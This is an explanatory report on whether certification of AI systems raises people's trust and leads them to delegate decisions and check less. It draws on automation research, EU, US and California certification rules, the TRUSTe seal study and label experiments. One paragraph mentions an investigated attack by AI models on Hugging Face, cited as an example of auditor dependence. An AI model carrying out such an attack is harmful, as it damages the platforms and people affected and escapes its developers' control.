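# Does trust in certified AI systems lead people to hand over decisions to AI?

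## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

An AI system is certified when a regulator, an accredited body or another third party states that it meets set criteria. Government approvals and private quality seals both count. Certification lets buyers and users judge systems they cannot test themselves, and one hope is that they will trust the systems that deserve trust. The worry is that people who trust a certified system will gradually hand decisions over to it and stop checking what it does.

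Imagine that a hospital emergency department buys triage software, certified by a regulator, that sorts arriving patients by urgency. In the first weeks, a nurse checks each suggested category against the patient and confirms or changes it. After six months, she confirms the routine ones at a glance. After two years, the software assigns the routine categories by itself, and nobody reviews them unless a patient complains.

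The claim that trust in certification produced this change has four steps:

1. The certificate raises the staff's trust in the tool.
2. Because they trust the tool, they let it make decisions.
3. They let it make more decisions the longer they use it.
4. Their checking of those decisions fades.

Any of these parts of the claim can be false while the rest are true. The staff might trust the tool because it was right about the last fifty patients, without ever having looked at the certificate. They might trust it and still read every case because hospital policy requires it. They might hand over routine triage on the first day and never extend the arrangement, in which case the delegation would not be gradual. Or they might hand over many decisions and still audit a sample every week.

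### Trust, reliance and delegation

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people work with automated systems. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. For example, a nurse trusts a triage tool if she expects it to help her get the sickest patients seen first, even though she cannot be sure it will and a patient will suffer if it does not.

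Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. Lee and See reject this definition because workload and self-confidence also shape what people intend and do, so a researcher who measures trust by behaviour will mistake their effects for trust. They instead borrow a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. In the hospital, the certificate leads people to believe that an outside body has examined the tool, trust is the attitude that grows from that belief, and the decision to follow the tool comes after that. Many surveys measure only *intention to use*, a questionnaire rating of how willing someone is to use a system. They don't record whether a nurse who ticks "I would follow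 this tool's advice" later follows it.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. It can occur without trust. For example, a nurse with forty people in the waiting room may doubt the tool but accept its categories because she has no time to form her own. Trust also doesn't always lead to reliance. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

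*Delegation* goes further than reliance because it gives the system authority to decide or act, so its output stands unless someone steps in. A nurse who reads a tool's suggested category and agrees with it is relying on the tool, whereas a hospital that lets the tool assign categories has delegated that decision. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine choosing how much of an inheritance an automated adviser should invest for them on its own. The sum measures how much the customer has delegated, because the software decides how to invest it.

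### Trustworthiness and calibration

*Trustworthiness* is how much a system deserves trust, regardless of what people believe about it. A triage tool that misses one heart attack in three is untrustworthy even if everyone in the department trusts it. Users rarely observe trustworthiness directly, so they form an impression from cues, such as a certificate.

Tausch and colleagues draw on two theories of why certification might work. In signalling theory, the developer knows far more about the product than the user does and uses a certificate to reveal what kind of product it is. In persuasion research, people either weigh an argument carefully or judge it quickly with little mental effort, and a seal suits quick judgment. A user who only glances at the seal may never ask which properties of the system it covers.

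*Calibration* is the match between how much people trust a system and how well it performs. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) plot perceived trustworthiness against actual trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal, with over-trust above it and under-trust below. If the triage tool is excellent with chest pain but poor with small children, a well-calibrated nurse relies on it for chest pain and uses her own judgment for small children.

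Lee and See add two refinements that matter for certificates. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A tool usually either has a certificate or doesn't, so two tools with quite different error rates can both have one, and a nurse who bases trust on the certificate alone will trust them equally. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the system as a whole. A certificate for adult triage may also raise trust in the tool's handling of children, which nobody examined.

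Trusting automation too little is also a failure. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation (over-reliance) from *disuse* (neglecting or underusing it). Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

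Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition an alarm detects is. Suppose one patient in a thousand has the condition, and an alarm catches every such patient but also goes off for 5% of the others. Staff will then hear roughly fifty false alarms for each true one. Wong and colleagues describe this problem in hospitals, where clinicians are worn out by frequent, unspecific medication warnings and override many of them.

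So a certificate that raises trust may do good. If the nurses had been ignoring a sound tool, raising their trust brings it closer to the level the tool's reliability justifies. The four-step claim is a warning only where trust ends up above that level, or where people check less than the risks require.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. The nurse is complacent if she knows the tool does badly with children but stops checking the categories it gives them. But she may be sensible to stop checking a category that the tool has never got wrong in ten thousand cases.

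The definition therefore needs a benchmark. According to SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, critics object that an observer can call someone complacent only by showing that the person checked the information less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to determine. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this problem for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention between tasks, so that researchers can compare a participant's monitoring with the strategy that has the lowest penalty.

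A falling rate of review does not by itself show complacency, because reviews catch fewer errors as a tool improves. Suppose a nurse's review takes two minutes per patient and always catches an error. If the tool errs once in 500 patients, nurses spend 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, for each error they catch. If the tool improves to one error in 5,000, catching each error takes about 167 hours. A hospital might readily spend that much time to catch a missed stroke, but not to keep a sprained ankle from waiting too long.

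*Automation bias* means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a nurse notices a man's slurred speech but sends him to the waiting room because the tool rated him low priority. Or nobody takes a patient's temperature because the tool gave no sepsis warning. Researchers differ on how to distinguish automation bias from complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use "automation bias" only for wrong advice and treat missing advice as a matter of complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) points out that the literature had mostly handled the two separately. For the four-step claim, the useful difference is that complacency concerns how much a person checks, while automation bias concerns the errors that get through, so a complacent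 nurse can go for months without an error if the tool makes none.

### Levels of automation

Calling a handover gradual requires a scale. The best-known one goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed it into a general framework. The table paraphrases the ten levels as reprinted in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014).

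| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only on request |
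| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it "decides" to |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human |

The important boundary for delegation is between level 5, where a decision takes effect only if someone approves it, and level 6, where it takes effect unless a nurse stops it. The imaginary hospital began at about level 5 and ended at level 7 or 8 for routine patients.

The 2000 framework applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A triage tool could work at a high level when it reads vital signs and at a low one when it assigns a category. A handover can therefore grow by moving up the scale within one task, or by spreading to further tasks at the same level. It can also grow without a change of level if the software still waits for approval but the nurse clicks "approve" without reading. The tool then formally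 remains at level 5 but in effect makes the decision. Measuring gradual delegation therefore requires recording both the authority the system formally holds and how often a person actually reviews its output.

Cummings reports the criticism that the scale divides work between human and computer and neglects how they collaborate, though she adds that nobody meant the levels as rigid design rules. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do. The numbers also only rank the levels and don't measure the distance between them. Going from level 2 to level 3 shortens the list of options, whereas going from 5 to 6 changes what happens when nobody is paying attention.

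### Rival explanations

Suppose that after a certified AI tool is introduced, people hand over more decisions to it and check its work less. Trust in the certificate is one of at least five possible explanations.

Staff may review less because the tool has improved, or because they have learned how good it was from the start. In *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, an opinion piece in the trade press, Coney observes that a team that does not measure how often it verifies outputs cannot tell an improved system from people who have stopped checking. Telling them apart requires records of both the tool's true error rate and the team's reviews. Planting a few known errors would help show whether anyone still catches them. If accuracy stays flat while reviews fall below any reasonable benchmark, improvement does not explain the fall. Learning from experience is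 harder to rule out. It also works through trust, but that trust comes from the tool's record rather than the certificate, so the first step of the claim fails, though the other three may hold.

The nurse might also skip reviews to save effort, since each one takes two minutes and usually changes nothing. If so, she should do fewer reviews on crowded nights and more on quiet ones, while her answers to a trust questionnaire stay the same. An experimenter could also test this by making checking quicker for half the staff without changing the certificate.

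Competition puts more pressure on managers than on nurses. A hospital may adopt automated triage because its neighbours use it to clear their waiting rooms faster, whatever its own staff think of the software. Parasuraman and Riley use the word *abuse* for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, and in such cases the decision doesn't depend on the operator's trust. If competition is the cause, delegation should follow soon after rivals delegate, for uncertified tools as much as for certified ones, and should come later in places that face little competition.

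The explanation hardest to separate from trust is that certification changes what a hospital is allowed to do, what it gets paid for, or who is blamed when something goes wrong. The law may require certification before the tool can be used. An insurer may reimburse only approved software, and a doctor sued for negligence may cite the approval in defence. Cummings notes that some engineers accept a human role in a system only because regulations require one. In those cases, if approval removed the requirement, the human role could be eliminated immediately without any change in trust.

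Because a certificate can both create trust in a tool and permit its use, the evidence has to come from situations where only one of these changes. A researcher could show a voluntary seal with no legal force to randomly chosen users of a tool and hide it from the rest. Law and payment could not explain any difference in what the two groups delegate. Payment rules might also change while the tool and its certificate stay the same. If delegation rises sharply when the new rules take effect, payment is a more likely cause than trust.

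Even if a certification seal clearly affected how much people delegate, that would not show whether trust was the reason. Tausch and colleagues hypothesized that better quality assurance increases the sum people invest, and that it does so entirely by increasing trust. Testing this requires measuring trust before people delegate, since trust reported later may not have been the reason they delegated. A nurse who stopped checking a tool's output because she was too busy may well say a year later that she trusts the tool.

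## What does a certificate for an AI system attest?

A nurse who trusts a triage tool because it is certified is relying on whoever examined it. That might be a government agency, a private auditor or, under some schemes that look like certification, the company that sells the tool. Schemes also differ in whether the examiner assesses the product or the company, and in what happens when the product changes.

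### The main kinds of certificate

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch reviewed 16 academic papers on who should certify AI. Many favoured a role for government. Supporters of commercial auditors argue that auditing firms have the skills and don't profit directly from the AI they examine. Supporters of self-declaration reply that outsiders often lack expertise and cannot keep up with the technology. Existing schemes use all three approaches.

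| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most sensitive uses | The maker | The system's documentation and the maker's own processes | Before sale, and after a substantial change |
| US medical device clearance | A government agency | Whether the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale | Before sale, and after a significant change |
| EU vehicle type approval | A government authority | A vehicle type against technical rules | Before sale, with later checks on production |
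| US vehicle self-certification | The manufacturer | Its vehicles against federal safety standards | Before sale; the regulator may test later |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A private certification body | How an organisation manages its AI work | Repeated audits |
| Voluntary seal | Whoever issues the seal | Whatever the issuer chooses | Varies |

In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A nurse using a triage tool cleared this way can conclude that the FDA considers it about as safe and effective as an older product for the use the maker described, but not that patients do better when her hospital uses it.

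In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator can test vehicles afterwards and order recalls. This is called self-certification, but it is not certification as defined earlier, because no third party makes the statement.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation rather than a product. An auditor checks whether the organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments for its AI work. A software company can meet the standard while selling a triage tool that performs poorly for child patients, because the auditor does not have to measure the tool's error rate.

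### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are part of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act already regulate. Others serve sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and appliances across Europe.

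Under Article 43 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makers assess their own systems in seven of Annex III's eight areas, with no outside body involved. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The maker confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation.

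The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. According to *Article 43*, the European Commission's summary of the rule, makers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

A CE mark on hiring software will therefore record the maker's own conclusion that it meets the requirements, so it won't be certification in the sense used here. Recruiters may not realise this if they don't know that a notified body's identification number follows the mark when one has taken part.

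The imaginary triage tool would probably get an outside examination. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, and that listing alone would let the maker assess the tool itself. But software that guides treatment generally counts as a medical device too, and European device law requires a notified body to assess most such software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, requires a system covered by both Annex III and a product law to follow the product law's procedure.

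Under the Omnibus, other products don't need outside examination by a notified body merely because they contain a high-risk AI component. If the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow official standards, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A product that contains AI may also have a CE mark that doesn't cover the AI. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. If a product needs outside assessment only for radio interference, that requirement does not make its AI high-risk. A speaker with a voice assistant could have a CE mark for its electronics even though nobody had assessed the assistant under the high-risk rules.

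### The legal position in late 2026

As of October 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market on those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies for years without any assessment under the Act. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

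For most high-risk systems, then, researchers cannot yet observe in the field whether people trust AI Act marks. Evidence on the four-step claim has to come from experiments with seals and from older schemes, such as medical device approval. After December 2027, marked and unmarked hiring tools will be on sale side by side, so researchers will be able to compare how much recruiters delegate to each. But the marked tools will tend to be newer and may be better, so recruiters may delegate more to them for reasons other than the mark.

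California has started by certifying those who examine AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. One gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency will designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

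In a version of SB 813 from shortly before the signing, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. As with ISO/IEC 42001, even a certified auditor could confirm that the controls exist without measuring how often the AI is wrong.

An early version of SB 813 would have had private organisations certify AI models. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a reason to seek certification, and perhaps to release systems with more authority, whether or not anybody trusted the certificate. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption.

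Other American measures are at an equally early stage. Audits under Illinois' SB 315 begin in 2028, and the September 2026 White House AI accord is voluntary.

### Lemons and signals

Economists have a standard account of why sellers want certificates. In a 1970 paper, George Akerlof described the "market for lemons", named after American slang for a bad used car. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and as they withdraw, the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls further.

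The same could happen with triage software. Suppose a good tool is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and a bad one $20,000, and half the tools on sale are good. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $60,000. If a good tool costs $80,000 a year to build and maintain, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Only bad tools are then left, and hospitals pay $20,000 for them.

A certificate can help good makers if it is too expensive for bad makers to get. Suppose the maker of a good tool can pass a demanding test for $10,000 a year, while the maker of a bad one would have to spend $90,000. Certification raises a tool's price by $80,000, to $100,000. Only the good maker gains from taking the test, so hospitals can infer quality from the certificate, which economists call a signal.

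If the test is so lax that the bad maker can pass it by spending $15,000, both makers will buy the certificate. Hospitals then can't use it to tell the makers apart, although those that don't realize this may still pay more for a certified system.

In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners sample labels for AI models, inspired by the EU's energy labels. One said the label made him feel like he was shopping for a washing machine, and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Buyers usually need such a label because they cannot check its claims themselves.

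### When worse sellers get the seal

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether real seals meet the condition. He studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy and safety. The best-known issuer was the company TRUSTe.

His test follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Write *t* for "the site is trustworthy" and *s* for "the site has a seal". A visitor who sees the seal should revise her estimate from P(t) to

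P(t | s) = P(s | t) × P(t) / P(s).

The estimate rises only if P(s | t) is greater than P(s), which means that trustworthy sites have the seal more often than sites in general. That is the same as saying that they have it more often than untrustworthy sites do:

P(s | t) > P(s | not t).

Visitors couldn't tell which sites were trustworthy, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million of the most popular sites with the seal issuers' membership lists.

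In the sample, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without one. By the same counts, about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail more of the tests.

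Economists call this pattern *adverse selection*, meaning that the sellers with the most to hide are the most eager to get the seal. Edelman attributes it to weak checking. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own assessments and earned fees from the sites it certified. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of his study, and concluded that none required a site to change anything. The share of untrustworthy members also grew, from none of 28 sites in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. To make that comparison, Edelman had to assume that sites behaving badly at the time of his study had always done so.

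TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings, replying that about 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. These claims and Edelman's result could both be true, because the sites that applied may have been worse to begin with than those that didn't.

A better objection is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor measured different things. TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy and informed choice, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep the seal. Signing up at one certified site led to 485 messages a week to a single address. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If he is right about this, some of the failure came from what TRUSTe examined rather than how carefully it did so.

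A second issuer, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local business association with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few cases, Edelman could not find a statistically significant difference between its members and other sites. The stricter checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine closed the programme to new applicants after he drafted the paper.

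### Does the result carry over to mandatory schemes?

This kind of adverse selection can occur only if sellers can choose whether to apply. If the law requires every hiring tool to have a CE mark, good and bad makers both need one, so buyers can't infer a maker's motives from it. A universal mark also doesn't help a buyer choose between the products on sale, because P(s | t) and P(s | not t) are both 1. A mandatory scheme protects buyers by keeping bad products off the market, and how well it does so depends on the checks and the penalties.

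The AI Act leaves makers some choices. If a maker concludes that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the Annex III list, the high-risk duties don't apply, and the maker only has to document its reasoning and register the system. Makers of older systems can put off assessment by not changing the design. Makers of biometric systems who use a notified body can generally choose which one, so a lenient body could attract more business.

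Under any scheme, a certifier can also depend on the company it examines. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reproduces an article that gives an example from AI auditing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and worked with a model from the same family as those in the attack. This doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong, but an auditor that cannot afford such work without the company's help is in a weak position to insist on more of it.

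Edelman's result is strongest as a warning about voluntary AI seals based on self-assessment. It does not imply that marked systems will be worse than unmarked ones under mandatory schemes, and no comparable count of AI systems exists yet. If the checks are weak, the more likely problem is that a nurse or recruiter will assume the mark means more than it does.

### Certified for one thing, used for another

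Even a strict and honest examiner assesses a particular version of a system, for a stated purpose, at a particular time. The hospital's triage tool and what it is used for may later change while the certificate stays the same.

The most frequent change is a software update. The FDA requires a new clearance when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but it can authorise a maker's plan for future changes in advance. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, it exempts changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment. Under both sets of rules, the maker usually first judges whether a change is big enough to report. Stricter rules on updates may also lead a maker to delay a useful correction to avoid a new assessment. The Omnibus gives makers of exempt systems an incentive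 to delay changes too, because these systems lose their exemption when their design changes significantly.

A hospital can also change what a system is used for without changing the software, by applying a tool tested on adults to children, or by asking a general-purpose chatbot to sort patients. Under the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of its maker. The European Union now requires the original maker to give that organisation technical documentation and information about known limitations and failure modes, unless the maker has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The chatbot's developer could say this in its terms, and the hospital would then have to find the failures itself.

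The patients can change while the software and its purpose stay the same. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate for AI in regulated products can last up to five years. If a new respiratory disease appeared in the second year, urgent cases might no longer have the symptoms the tool was trained to recognise. The Act requires the maker to keep monitoring the tool after sale, but the nurse would see the same mark as before until the maker corrected the problem.

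## Does a certificate make people trust an AI system more?

The claim depends first on certificates raising trust. To test this, researchers usually describe an imaginary AI system to members of the public, tell some or all of them that it has earned a label, and ask how much they would trust it. People usually give higher ratings when there is a label, but the increase ranges from modest to very large, and one experiment found no overall increase.

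### Ratings before and after a label

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 people in Switzerland that matched the national census in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes scenario (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan application) and one low-stakes scenario (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each scenario and how willing they would be to use it.

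The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal that companies can apply for. Outside auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated the same two scenarios again, this time knowing that the AI had earned the label.

| Rating (0–100) | Before | After | Rise | Rise in standard deviations |
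|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.51 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 0.48 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 0.50 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 | 0.27 |

The last column shows the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, a measure of how much those changes varied from person to person. All four increases were statistically significant, but the label affected trust less than the task did. Even with a label, people trusted the high-stakes systems less than they trusted the low-stakes systems without one.

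Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label has a stronger effect when the stakes are high. The difference is clearest for willingness to use the AI. For trust, it is only about 2.6 points out of 100, and it almost disappears in the last column.

Some of the increase may come from the survey itself. No participants rated the scenarios twice without seeing a label, so the researchers could not tell how much the ratings would have changed anyway. Between the two ratings, they also asked whether a label would make participants more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. Those participants might then have raised their ratings to stay consistent, or because they had guessed what the researchers expected. Remembering the first rating could also have made the increase smaller, if people were reluctant to change their minds.

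### Comparing people who saw a label with people who didn't

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to randomly chosen participants and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. In the main scenario, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides whom to interview. The label came with an explanation of what it meant.

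The participants rated three sets of statements on seven-point scales. The first set measured *cognitive trust* (e.g. "MyJob is competent"). The second measured *affective trust*, which concerns goodwill and integrity (e.g. "MyJob cares about my well-being"). The third measured intention to use (e.g. "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future"). The table shows the difference a label made in each of the three studies.

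| Participants | Comparison | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 volunteers, mostly in Germany | Simple label or no label | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 232 volunteers, mostly in Germany | Simple label or no label | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| The same 232 volunteers | Detailed label or no label | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 846 people, nearly all in the UK | Detailed label or a notice that the system has none | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

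An increase of 2.21 points would take someone from mild disagreement with "I will use AI systems like MyJob" to mild agreement. It is twice the increase in the study of 128 people, although both studies used the same scenario and recruited people through social media and direct messages. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well) do not overlap, running from 0.61 to 1.59 in the smaller study and from 1.93 to 2.48 in the larger one.

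Careless answers may explain part of the gap. To catch inattentive participants, the researchers included the statement "I have never used a smartphone." They excluded 38 of 166 people in the smaller study for agreeing with it, and 7 of 239 in the larger one. If some of the remaining 128 also answered carelessly, the label's effect would have looked smaller than it was. Some volunteers in the larger study may also have known the researchers or guessed what they were testing.

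The UK study gives the best estimate, because it is the largest and the researchers asked for a sample that resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. It found the smallest effect on intention to use of the three studies. The 0.64 points in the table are the difference between the group averages, or about 0.43 standard deviations. De Almeida and colleagues report an effect of 0.55 from a statistical model, but this seems to apply only to low-stakes systems. The same model implies an effect of about 0.72 for high-stakes systems.

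The UK study also told all participants that some AI systems have a certification label, and told those who saw no label that the system "has not received a certification label." In the two smaller studies, the comparison group only read about MyJob. Being told that a system has no label could sound like a warning, so some of the gap in the UK study may come from lower trust in the uncertified system rather than higher trust in the certified one. This should have made the label's effect look bigger, yet its effects on cognitive trust and intention to use were still the smallest of the three studies. The larger effects in the other two studies are therefore probably due in good part to who took part.

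In the UK study, half the participants rated high-stakes systems such as MyJob, while the others rated low-stakes ones such as a music recommender called MyMusic. The label's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. This may not contradict the Swiss survey, in which the label raised willingness to use AI by 3.8 points more when the stakes were high, or roughly 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. In the UK study, De Almeida and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.56, which includes both the Swiss difference and zero.

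The researchers expected a label to raise cognitive trust more than affective trust, because experts can check competence more easily than goodwill. They found this only in the study of 232 people. In the UK study, affective trust rose at least as much as cognitive trust. This suggests that people take a label as a reason to think well of a system in general or, in Lee and See's terms, that their trust has low specificity.

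### Does trust explain the effect on intention to use?

For the second step of the claim, it matters whether a label makes people want to use a system because they trust it more. De Almeida and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides the label's total effect into parts. In the study of 128 people, the effect on intention to use was made up of:

1.10 = 0.50 (through cognitive trust) + 0.36 (through affective trust) + 0.24 (everything else)

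The remaining 0.24 could easily be due to chance, so the researchers conclude that trust fully accounts for the effect. They reached the same conclusion in the UK study.

This calculation assumes that trust causes intention to use. The experiment did not test that, because the researchers could randomly assign who saw a label but not who trusted the system. Participants also answered the questions about trust and intention within minutes of each other, and someone with a good overall impression of MyJob would probably give high ratings on both. In the study of 232 people, the standardised coefficient linking cognitive trust to intention to use was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together, so the two scales may largely have measured the same impression.

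### What happens to systems without a label?

In the UK study, everyone rated two systems. One group saw a label on only one of them, and the control group saw no labels. De Almeida and colleagues wanted to know whether labelling one system would make people trust the other less.

The group that saw a label gave the unlabelled system an average of 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 in the control group. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. Affective trust was only slightly lower, and that difference could be due to chance.

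A substantial part of a label's advantage comes from lower ratings for the unlabelled system. People who saw a label rated their intention to use the labelled system 1.01 points higher than the unlabelled one. Of this gap, 0.64 points came from rating the labelled system higher than the control group did, and 0.29 from rating the unlabelled system lower. The remaining 0.08 is the difference between the two systems in the control group.

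Suppose two triage tools perform equally well, but only one is certified because only its maker paid for an audit. A hospital might trust the uncertified tool less than it deserves. Treating a missing certificate as a sign of lower quality would be reasonable if nearly every good tool had one, but not when a scheme is new and most makers haven't applied.

The researchers found that the order of the ratings made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on this result. Half the participants rated the systems in reverse order. If the label stayed with the same system, they rated the unlabelled system before seeing any label, so seeing one could not have lowered their ratings. Order would therefore probably have mattered if seeing the label first had caused the drop, although all the participants had already read that certification labels exist.

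Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a green, yellow or red label showing how well they met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, and others had no label. Participants gave green-labelled products the highest ratings for trust, acceptance and intention to use, and red-labelled products the lowest. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow-labelled ones, so they did not always treat a missing label as a bad sign.

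*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 102 people, in which Pfeuffer collected ratings of unlabelled products before anyone saw a label. The labels covered only data security and privacy, but people again rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the middle-level label. Seeing labels on some products therefore does not seem to have made people in her experiments much more suspicious of unlabelled ones.

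The notice in the UK study may explain why its participants reacted differently. Most products without a seal don't come with a notice that they lack one. As Pfeuffer points out, people who see no label may assume that nobody has assessed the product yet.

The red labels lowered trust below the level for unlabelled products. An ordinary certificate cannot do this, because a system that fails the assessment goes without one. If the colours matched how well systems perform, traffic-light labels could improve calibration by lowering trust in bad systems as well as raising it in good ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted green products more than other participants did and red products less, although Pfeuffer warns that this pattern may partly reflect ratings near the bottom of the scale.

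Pfeuffer reports the strength of her evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if an effect exists with how probable they are if it doesn't:

BF = P(data | effect) / P(data | no effect)

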